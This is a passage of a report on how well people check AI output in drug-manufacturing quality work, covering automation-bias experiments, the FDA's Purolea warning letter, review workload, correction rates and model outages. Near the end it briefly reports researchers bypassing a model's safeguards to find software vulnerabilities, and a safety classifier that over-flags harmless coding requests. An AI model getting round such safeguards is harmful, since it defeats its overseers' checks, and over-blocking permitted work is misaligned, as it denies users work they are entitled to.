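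If reviewers caught a third of the AI system's errors, the hypothetical plant with 1,000 deviations would have about 43 errors in its record, compared with 30 if the work were done by hand. Beck's results suggest that the catch rate would differ between fields in the record. A specialist with the log open may well spot that 2 minutes should be 22, but someone who has to notice that the AI system misapplied the definition of "major" is in the same position as the workers who caught 31% of errors.

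### When a person and an AI do better together

An AI tool can still be useful when people catch few of its errors, because its correct suggestions also fix people's own mistakes. In Chanda's study, physicians who saw CORA's answers changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. With CORA, they were right in 82.6% of decisions, which was better than physicians alone but worse than CORA alone (87.5%).

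*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

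The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds in pictures, people got 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Across all the experiments, people with the AI outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (effect size 0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

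A medicines firm that meets the pass mark in draft Annex 22 will often have a model at least as good as its specialists, and in such cases reviewers tended to lower the AI's accuracy. The quality unit must still approve the record, so the more useful comparison for a plant is between specialists using the AI and specialists working alone, and that evidence favours using the tool.

In a newer analysis covering only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search the literature, select 420 papers and extract the numbers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested AI alone.

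As *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the earlier paper found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022–23. This might have meant that the gap was closing, but the 2026 figures don't support that. Those figures are provisional because the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each step, and the measure mixes speed, accuracy and quality.

### Experience, training and attitude

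Experience helps people catch wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to rely on. In the mammography experiment, readers with moderate experience got 81.3% of images right when the suggestion was correct and 24.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, at 45.5%, but that was still far below the 82.3% they managed with correct ones.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated the scans on which the AI raised false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI, though 30 readings are too few to rule out a modest effect. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence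 Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after the researchers had told them that the system was unreliable.

Experience probably protects reviewers against wrong suggestions because an expert already has an answer to compare with the machine's, so the tool also adds less for experts. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the work of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. When the model's output was biased, most of the gain disappeared. At the capsule plant, a new specialist would gain the most from suggested severity classes and would be the least able to catch a wrong one.

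Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. All the physicians in the Pakistan trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and faulty advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. Because both groups took the course, the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

Reviewers' attitudes to AI also seem to affect how well they check it. A week before the task, Beck and colleagues asked some of their participants how they felt about AI and automation. The sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. According to the magazine Medical Economics, people often override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate, and highly trained experts do this most. A plant that chose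 sceptical reviewers would probably catch more errors but also reject more correct suggestions.

### Explanations, citations and confidence scores

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations of the AI's choice nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

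Chanda and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why these results differ. In their study, physicians judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 76.9% of cases if at least one source seemed to support it, and in 34.0% if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 if none did. People follow the AI more when its sources seem to support it, whether it is right or wrong.

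The physicians themselves decided what counted as support, so causation may partly run the other way, since someone already inclined to accept an answer may read its sources generously. However, a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), points in the same direction. Clinicians given systematically biased AI recommendations became less accurate, and pictures showing what the AI had relied on didn't restore their accuracy.

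Explanations may work better when people find out afterwards whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Where participants got explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. These comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways.

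At the capsule plant, the risk is that the AI system suggests the wrong deviation class alongside a genuine quotation. If it misreads 22 minutes as 2, it may suggest "minor" and correctly quote the procedure's definition of a minor deviation. The quotation matches the suggestion, so the specialist has to check the duration in the log before judging whether the quotation applies.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

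A plant could ask specialists to choose a class before opening the AI suggestion. The physicians in Chanda's study worked in this order and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

There is also no good evidence that using AI as a first rather than a second opinion makes a large difference to accuracy. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI in one of these two ways. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, and neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

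The stronger reason to answer first is that it records disagreements with the AI, which software can act on. In Chanda's study, sending every disagreement to a second physician would have flagged at least 48 of CORA's 92 errors, compared with the 31 that physicians corrected on their own. It would also have flagged the 171 cases in which CORA was right and the physician wrong. Together these make up 30% of all decisions, so the rule would take a lot of work. It would also miss cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake.

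### Rare errors

People watching for a rare signal are less likely to detect it as it becomes rarer and as the watch goes on. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this decline as well documented in human-factors research. If it applies to reviewers, they would catch a smaller share of errors from an AI system that makes fewer of them, as in the earlier example where a better model left the record no more accurate.

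Experiments on AI suggestions provide only indirect evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose finished work sometimes had a defect with no sign of it on the screen. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed in the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an obvious failure makes people careful only briefly. People who missed a defect were often very confident in their check.

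Beck and colleagues tried to shape participants' expectations by making the first three AI suggestions either all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how many errors participants caught in the next seven suggestions. Three examples may be too few to change people's habits, or people may already have settled views of AI.

In Lijo's test, an AI reviewer that was told the true error rate checked either every line or none in almost every brief. It switched near the error rate at which checking was no longer worthwhile. If a busy specialist behaves the same way, a plant would see normal review and then, at some point, almost none, rather than a gradual decline.

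The best evidence from a system with few errors is a crossover trial of AI for reading lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. The researchers counted 12 observations in which a pathologist made a diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's error. That is a tenth of the AI's errors, a much smaller share than in the mammography experiment, so people don't always miss rare errors. But the count leaves out errors that the pathologist would have made without the AI, and the pathologists could always see the tissue image.

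The trial also shows why researchers prefer to run these experiments with AI suggestions that have a high error rate. They need 5,000 judgements to observe 100 wrong suggestions from a system that errs 2% of the time, and the 44 physicians in Pakistan made 264 judgements in total.

### What people fail to notice is missing

A reviewer can't tell from a draft alone what it leaves out, as the Purolea case showed. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, concludes that a lawyer can't meet the duty to catch omissions by reviewing only the output, even in principle.

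That goes too far for some quality records. The same paper contrasts drafting text with the older task of sorting a fixed pile of documents, where one can measure the share of relevant documents the software found because the pile is finite. The batches that ran through the coating machine are also a finite set, unlike the possible causes of a stuck valve.

In the breast screening study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists using AI detected 7% fewer of the cancers, correctly cleared 28% more of the healthy women, and took 13 seconds per examination instead of 21. The AI seems to have led to omission errors, since these results are what one would expect if the radiologists looked less hard at images it hadn't marked. This trade-off may be reasonable in a screening programme, because false alarms also do harm. A faster review that misses an affected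 batch is harder to justify in a deviation file.

Human review can work well on errors that people can see. According to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. But omissions may be more common than made-up content. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites rates of 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for made-up content in clinical summaries written by language models. It adds that a summary can contain only true statements and still reverse the meaning of its source by leaving things out.

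None of these experiments reports the same reviewers' catch rates for both false statements and omissions. A plant could measure both by adding known errors of each kind to its own review queue.

### Remedies

**A second opinion on the suggestion.** The remedy with the best evidence is a signal of how reliable each suggestion is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases each with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green-to-red traffic light. The rating was the average from three other language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (1.4 to 13.9).

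The interval is wide enough that the benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The trial also can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. If the traffic light produced most of the benefit, the gain depends on the other models not sharing ChatGPT's mistakes.

**Requiring a correction for each rejection.** Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type the correct value whenever they rejected one. Those participants rejected fewer values, so they missed more errors but wrongly changed fewer correct values. Overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement and 66% without), so the requirement mainly replaced unnecessary corrections with missed errors. In a quality record, a missed error is usually worse than an unnecessary correction. The result supports the earlier suggestion that a screen should require an entry for accepting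 as well as for rejecting, but nobody in this experiment had to justify accepting a value.

**Bonus pay.** In the same experiment, half of the participants could win £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, but it was small, and participants may already have been trying hard. Bonuses also won't help much when people miss errors because they don't understand the definition.

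**Feedback.** Berger and colleagues found that studies which told participants the right answer after each case tended to report better combined performance by people and AI, by 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69). Only 10 of the 74 papers gave this feedback, and none of them randomly assigned who received it. A plant can't easily give feedback on real deviations, because it may take months to learn that one was misclassified, but it can for planted errors, where it already knows the answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, however, people stayed just as confident after seeing how the previous round had turned out. A monthly score may therefore help less than showing a specialist the exact line they missed.

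In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, and the result (0.22) could easily be due to chance. For the plant, dividing the work would mean that the AI drafts the description and searches old files, while the specialist chooses the class without an AI suggestion that could sway the choice.

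### From the laboratory to the plant

None of these studies recruited quality specialists. Most tested clinicians, whose task is often harder than applying a decision tree and who usually had no log to consult. Quality specialists in a plant may therefore catch a larger share of AI errors than these studies found.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. A specialist who has accepted suggestions every working day for two years may check much less carefully than someone who started half an hour ago. In the experiments with planted errors, between 22% and 57% of the suggestions were wrong. A participant who has just caught two mistakes in six cases has good reason to look for a third, whereas reviewers at a plant whose model is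 98% accurate may go weeks without seeing one.

The breast screening study allows a rare direct comparison of the two settings. Its researchers included many more cancers than a normal screening programme would contain. Without AI, the study's radiologists found markedly more of the cancers and raised markedly more false alarms than the original screening had.

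## Review in practice, from inspection findings to workload

In most of the experiments, researchers knew which suggestions were wrong because they had planted the errors. Companies don't know this in everyday work, so the evidence about their review is indirect. It comes from inspectors, consultants, edit logs and timesheets, much of it outside drug manufacturing.

### The Purolea letter

In late October 2025, the FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, the small firm that had used AI to write its quality documents. The plant in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic products, including one for shingles and one for genital herpes. Most of the problems described in the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), dated 2 April, were unrelated to software.

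The investigator saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading-bay door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outside when it opened. The firm released products without testing them for microbes. It relied on ingredient suppliers' certificates without checking that their tests were reliable, although contamination of some ingredients of this kind has caused fatal poisonings worldwide. Its quality unit didn't ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA also classed the shingles and herpes products as unapproved new drugs. None of these findings was specific to the use of AI.

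The FDA addressed AI in a separate passage under the quality unit's failures. It treated the failure to check documents written by AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as a violation of section 211.22(c).

The agency also described the firm as over-reliant on AI, citing as an example the owner's reply that the AI agent had never mentioned process validation. Only someone who already knew the rule would have noticed that gap by reading the generated procedures more closely.

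The published letter doesn't identify any specific mistakes in the generated documents, so the case doesn't show how accurate the AI was. It is also unclear whether the AI caused the missing validation, since a firm that didn't test its products for microbes might well have skipped validation anyway.

Reports differ on what made the letter a first. BioSpace wrote that it appeared to be the FDA's first warning letter to deal explicitly with AI in drug manufacturing, but three earlier warning letters had mentioned AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*. Asa Waldstein, founder of the consultancy Apex Compliance, wrote in a commentary that this letter was the first to discuss in detail good practice and possible flaws when firms use AI in quality systems.

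The FDA applied an existing rule, so only the details of the case were new. James Boiani, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green who specialises in FDA matters, told BioSpace that he considers the case a traditional enforcement action in which AI played a large part. The agency has often complained about a lack of quality unit oversight, but in his view this case differed because the firm had replaced people with software.

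### How much review is enough

The FDA wrote to Purolea, which has stopped making drugs, that if it starts again and uses AI, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". By late May, Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, had made the same point about drug makers in general. *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes him as saying that an expert from the quality unit must clear AI output "before it can be acted upon". He added that the agency will treat over-reliance on AI as a CGMP violation.

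In the article, lawyers at Boiani's firm ask how much review this means in practice. One possible standard would let companies review less as they gather evidence that a tool is reliable, and they think this could encourage innovation. Until the FDA says whether it accepts such a standard, quality staff have little reason to check less, because they may have to answer for any violation.

Section 211.68 supports the lawyers' idea by allowing less checking of more reliable computer systems. But Section 211.22(c) makes no such allowance for procedures and specifications, which the quality unit must always approve. A cleaning procedure drafted by AI clearly falls under the approval rule. The severity class of the overheated pellets is harder to place, because it is both computer output and a judgement that decides whether anyone investigates.

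The FDA's wording requires a person to clear each output but doesn't specify how closely that person must look. If the capsule plant clears 1,000 severity suggestions a year, review takes 167 hours at ten minutes each and 17 hours at one minute each. The plant could claim to have "reviewed and cleared" every suggestion in both cases, though one minute is hardly enough time to open the machine log.

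There is a good argument for requiring a reviewer's signature on everything. Few plants have the 300 or so critical deviations they would need to show that a model rarely gets them wrong, and a vendor can change the model after the test. But reviewers may grow careless with a very reliable tool and sign without checking.

For now the strict position seems safer, because few firms could prove that their tool needs less review, but this position protects patients only if the people who sign have time to check.

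The FDA may clarify this. Vernessa Pollard, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told BioSpace she expects guidance on AI in manufacturing within one to two years. The National Law Review article suggests that the agency could also set up a voluntary programme to assess AI tools, so that manufacturers wouldn't each have to validate the same tool alone. Direct regulation has a rare precedent in the FDA's licensing of the reagents that manufacturers use to detect bacterial toxins, but the lawyers think the agency is unlikely to regulate AI quality tools this way under its current policy.

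**Drug-safety guidance is more flexible.** Pharmacovigilance is the work of collecting and assessing reports of drug side effects. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which develops guidance in this field, published its report on AI on 4 December 2025, according to its *Working groups* page. According to minutes of a meeting that June (CIOMS, 2025), the report's principles include human oversight, which firms should adjust to how the AI is used.

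RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI* quotes definitions of two kinds of human oversight. With a human "in the loop", a person and a machine reach the decision together. With a human "on the loop", the machine makes a decision or returns a result, and a person checks it. CIOMS would base the kind and amount of oversight on the risk of the task.

Letting a machine decide first and having a person check later would not meet Davis's condition that someone clear the output before anyone acts on it. Both positions can apply within one company. If a patient complains that her capsules didn't work and that she felt ill, the complaint may go to both the quality unit and the drug-safety department. An AI tool could sort it in both places, but the quality unit would have a stricter duty to review the output. Because the FDA enforces the law and CIOMS issues recommendations, a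 firm that wants one procedure for both departments would have to follow the FDA.

### Review when output doubles

Software companies keep some of the best records of review under pressure, because their tools log every change, reviewer and comment. Their unit of work is the pull request, a proposed program change that a colleague normally reviews before it is accepted.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one unnamed company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them completed. They came close in the tenth month. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, up from almost none.

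Each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more of them than people did. When people did review, they increasingly approved without commenting.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and so did later fixes. This may mean the AI-written code was good and there was little to comment on, but these measures count only problems that someone noticed. A broken software feature tends to draw complaints quickly, whereas a deviation wrongly filed as minor may draw none for months.

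He and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company also had unusually good conditions for AI, with no limits on use. The rise in reviewers' workload comes from a before-and-after comparison at this one firm.

Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), analysed 278,790 code review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code, so AI-written code may take more work to review properly. But Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the public platform GitHub get no review at all, and that the reviewers of the rest are mostly other AI agents.

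A medicines plant can't leave a critical deviation without a signature, but its specialists can approve without comment, just as software developers do. AI lets developers write more code, but drafting deviation reports faster doesn't cause more deviations, so the workload per reviewer at a plant rises mainly if the company cuts staff. In the earlier example, a company with 40 records a day cut its team from 18 specialists to ten, which raised the load from 2.2 records each to four, nearly the same increase as at the software company.

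### The hours review takes

Few studies count the hours people spend on review. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (Goruslu, 2026) gives a rough estimate for a task close to root-cause analysis. Language models classified 374 resolved defects at a large software company by how the program had failed, and for some defects they also inferred the human error behind the failure. People spent about 100 to 150 hours on the project, mostly reviewing and correcting the AI's classifications.

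That is 16 to 24 minutes per record. The total also includes writing the prompts and covers several analyses of each record, so a single classification took less time. Goruslu, who worked as a consultant at the company, did most of the review himself and doesn't report how long the same analyses would have taken by hand. The figure shows that review can be substantial work, but it doesn't show whether the AI saved time.

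The company also avoided some of the review by adding a drop-down field in which the engineer who fixed a defect chose its origin. Engineers said that recording the origin, the cause and the fix usually took only a few minutes while they still remembered the work. Goruslu considers the engineers' choice more reliable than the AI's inference because the origin often depends on context that isn't in the text. At the capsule plant, asking the maintenance technician about the valve that night might likewise be quicker than having an AI system infer the cause from brief notes weeks later.

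The largest reported time saving in the medicines industry comes from writing documents for regulators. Drug makers file an Investigational New Drug application to ask the FDA for permission to start testing a drug in people. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, used a language-model tool called AutoIND to write summaries of animal and laboratory studies for two past applications by the drug maker Takeda. The first drafts took 3.7 and 2.6 hours. Experienced writers estimated that each would take about 100 hours by hand.

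That is a 97% saving on the first draft, but the study didn't measure how long it would take to edit the draft into something a company could submit. The drafts were three to five times as long as those written by experts, and the study estimated that 70% to 80% of cases needed cutting. The overall saving may well still be large, since the tool would have saved at least half the time if the extra editing took less than about 46 hours.

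The quality scores show the same weakness as the earlier experiments, in which the AI drafts contained more omissions than false statements. A single experienced assessor scored both sets of drafts. Every section scored over 89% for correctness, but the toxicology summaries, where a missing result can matter a great deal, scored only 32% and 59% for completeness.

The study also reports that the drafts contained no critical regulatory errors, but this doesn't fit its own definition of a critical error. That definition includes leaving out a mandatory analysis of whether the animals received the intended doses of the drug, and every draft omitted that analysis.

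Takeda and Weave, which sells the tool, paid for the study, and their staff carried it out. The tool used a 2024 model, and newer models may leave out less. Whoever judges the drafts would still need a checklist of what a summary must contain.

Drug-safety departments handle many similar reports under legal deadlines, much like the complaint teams in a quality unit. In *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist*, Bayer's drug-safety team in France documented cases with and without the tool. Staff spent less time on documentation with it, though the study covered only 122 cases over four months. Bayer planned to extend the tool to its other local drug-safety teams.

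The tools do less well on judgement. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* rates language models as still below the standard needed to judge how likely it is that a drug caused a reported reaction.

### How often reviewers change the AI's work

The clearest count of corrections comes from *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how waste heat from buildings, traffic and people warms cities. The researchers had a language model extract findings from 577 papers, then checked the results on a screen that showed each paper beside the extracted information. They changed or rejected the AI's work in 627 of their 959 decisions (65%).

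The AI was not necessarily wrong 65% of the time, because the researchers tightened their definition of evidence as they read more. An answer that was acceptable under the old instructions could fail under the new ones. The quality unit at the capsule plant would face the same problem if it revised its severity procedure halfway through a count. The researchers' project involved only one team and one topic.

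Li and colleagues used the corrections to improve the tool. For instance, a reviewer noticed that the AI was reporting temperature effects from papers that had not separated waste heat from other effects of urban growth. The team added a rule against this to the instructions and reran the extraction. A better instruction can prevent the same mistake in every later record, whereas the work of correcting outputs one by one grows with the number of outputs.

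A plant could do this too. If specialists keep entering "duration misread" as their reason for changing a class, the plant could have the software take the duration from the machine log, although it might then have to retest the tool.

The researchers also concluded that people should delegate a task to AI only if they know enough to judge the result. Purolea's owner had relied on AI to learn what the law required but didn't know the law well enough to judge the answer.

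Hospitals have published more on corrections. The review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot study of 356 clinical notes that software drafted from conversations between doctors and patients. Of these notes, 18% had omissions, 11.5% contained made-up content, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. Clinicians edited a median of 9% of the text. Light editing can therefore include important corrections.

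The same review describes AI-drafted discharge summaries in rehabilitation that took a median of 10 minutes to complete instead of 23. But when 11 of them were checked, nine had at least one error that needed a therapist's attention. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but it shows that a tool can save time and still need careful review.

Correction rates also depend on who reviews. In *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support*, two nurses reviewed 188 AI drafts written for patients with bladder cancer. Seven drafts needed no editing, 122 needed minor changes, 52 needed major changes, and the nurses judged that the other seven should be withheld or rewritten. The nurses initially disagreed on how much revision 48 of the drafts (about a quarter) needed.

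Anyone who quotes a correction rate should therefore say what counts as a correction. The plant's rate for those drafts would be 96% if it counted every edit, but 31% if it counted only major changes and drafts to withhold. For a deviation, the number of changed severity classes is a better indicator of safety than the number of changed sentences.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* mentions a study in which an AI system and manual reviewers extracted data for hospital quality reports and agreed 90% of the time. Researchers examined ten of the disagreements and found that the manual reviewers were wrong in four. A plant that counts every disagreement as an AI error would underestimate its model's accuracy.

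### What a low rejection rate means

A plant's software can easily count how often reviewers change or reject the model's suggestions. A manager may take a low count as proof that the model is good, while an inspector may suspect that nobody is checking, and the count alone can't show who is right.

In the invented example below, three plants each receive 1,000 suggestions, and reviewers change 20 of them.

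| Plant | Wrong suggestions | Wrong ones corrected | Correct ones spoiled | Total changed | Errors in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewers | 20 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Poor model, careless reviewers | 150 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 134 |
| Excellent model, overcautious reviewers | 5 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 17 |

All three plants would report a 2% rejection rate, but the plant with the poor model would have over 30 times as many errors in its record as the plant with the good model and careful reviewers.

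In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari described a deviation tool that underrated events at an unnamed client's packaging site. Reviewers approved every classification, so the rejection rate gave no warning. This looks like careless acceptance, although the reviewers may have been following their procedure. The tool also proposed content for each CAPA, so a reviewer may have seen a low classification next to a modest plan, and each would have made the other look reasonable.

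A high rejection rate can also overstate how often an AI system is wrong. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which an AI system had warned clinicians that something in the record looked wrong or harmful. The experts rated 92% of the AI's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians didn't follow the advice in 23% of the cases, more than five times the rate at which the experts found it unsafe or inappropriate. The experts judged the clinicians' own decisions to be unjustified in 72% of all the cases.

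An independent check helps to tell these situations apart. In Goruslu's project, the AI had inferred the origin of 121 defects, and he judged all 121 correct when he checked them. He and the company's senior managers also reviewed a wider sample of 71 defects, which included origins that engineers had entered, and confirmed 88% of the origins. A manager who had not helped to design the categories then classified 55 of the defects without seeing the earlier answers, and agreed on 80% of the origins (95% confidence interval 68% to 88%).

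The samples differ, so most of the mistakes may have been in the engineers' entries. But a person who checks an answer he can already see, in a system he helped to build, may also find fewer mistakes than someone who starts from the evidence. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories, similar to "minor" and "major". For the plant, a blind second classification of about 50 deviations would take little work and could show that the specialists' approval rate is too high.

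Checking the approval log takes less work than planting errors and can also reveal superficial review. If a specialist signs 30 severity classes in ten minutes, they clearly didn't open the machine log. The classes may still be right, but the signatures add little evidence that they are.

The plant should also audit what the AI system left out, though a clean sample doesn't guarantee that nothing is missing. Li and colleagues had a language model decide which of about 3,000 search results to include in a review. When they ran the same screening again on 2,497 results the model had confidently rejected, it flagged 154 for another look, and 25 of those belonged in the review. They then checked random samples of the remaining rejections. None of the 60 results in the medium-confidence sample was relevant, but nine had looked doubtful enough that the team checked the rest of that group and found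 12 more papers that belonged.

Finding no misses in a sample of 60 is compatible with a miss rate of about 5%, which explains the result. The researchers found the missed papers because the doubtful cases led them to keep looking. A plant that samples 60 deviations rated "minor" and finds no mistakes should likewise check how many of them the senior specialist hesitated over.

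## Outages and withdrawn models

The backlog formulas used invented outages of five and 13 working days. Real technical failures mostly end within hours, and the AI comes back unchanged. A provider may also withdraw a model by choice or on a government's orders, and the model may then be unavailable for weeks or permanently.

### Uptime in working hours

Providers usually state reliability as uptime, the percentage of time a service is available. *Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* describes a hospital in Salt Lake City whose information system had 99.85% uptime, or 13.14 hours of downtime a year, including nights and weekends. A team on a single shift works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so it would lose about three working hours if outages were spread evenly.

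| Uptime | Hours down a year | Working hours lost, one shift |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 | 20 |
| 99.5% | 43.8 | 10 |
| 99.85% | 13.1 | 3 |
| 99.9% | 8.8 | 2 |

Real downtime comes in blocks. The same paper cites an emergency department whose record system failed 12 times between May 2016 and December 2017, for an average of about five hours each and 58 hours in total, which is an uptime of roughly 99.6%. For the team that receives 40 records a day, a five-hour outage in working time would create a backlog of about nine records, which it could clear in a day. If the team took half an hour to declare each switch, it would also spend six hours waiting over 12 outages.

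A vendor's availability figure may be an average over many customers and may count a slow service as available. The plant can calculate its own figure from the automatic test requests it sends to detect outages.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, a US AI company, released the language model Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It received an export control order that Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It was after 11 pm in most of Europe, and a plant there might not have noticed until a request failed during the night shift.

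Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the model was withdrawn. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed that this justified the withdrawal, because it found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The model had been unavailable for about 18 days, 12 of them full working days.

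If the team in the earlier example had relied on Fable 5, it would have built up a backlog of 180 records that took another 18 working days to clear. The emergency department's 58 hours of downtime, even if they had all fallen in working hours, would have left a backlog of about 109 records, spread over 12 outages. If it had handled records in order of arrival, the team would also have exceeded the tolerable limits for field alerts and urgent device reports.

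No careful plant would have depended on a model three days after its release, because it couldn't have finished testing the model by then. But a government could issue the same kind of order against a model that plants had used for a year, leaving them no time to prepare.

Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so a plant that had already tested one of them could have switched to it on the Monday. A substitute from the same company helps when an order names a single model, but it wouldn't help if an order covered everything the company sells.

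Access also came back unevenly. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. It restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July and promised to do the same on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. A plant using Fable 5 through one of those clouds might have waited longer.

The service was also different when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests, and acknowledged that it would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose an investigator at the capsule plant asks why the coating machine's control software raised no alarm at 47 °C. If the classifier wrongly flagged the question as an attempt to find security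 flaws, the answer would come from a model the plant might never have tested. The plant's audit trail should therefore record which model answered each request, not only the model the plant selected.

### Retirement with notice

Providers usually give some warning before retiring a model in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns, *Deprecations*, sets a minimum notice period of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. OpenAI may withdraw preview models, which it releases for early use, with two weeks' notice. It may move faster if safety or compliance requires it, so these periods offer little protection against an order like the one on Fable 5.

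Even with notice, a tested model may have a short working life. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 would shut down on 11 December, 16 months after its date. A plant that took six months to test that version and put it into service would have had ten months of use from it. The recommended replacement may not last long either. OpenAI shut down its o1-mini model in October 2025 and recommended o4-mini, which it then scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026. A plant that followed the recommendation would have had to test two replacements in about a year.

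The plant can also lose the parts around the model:

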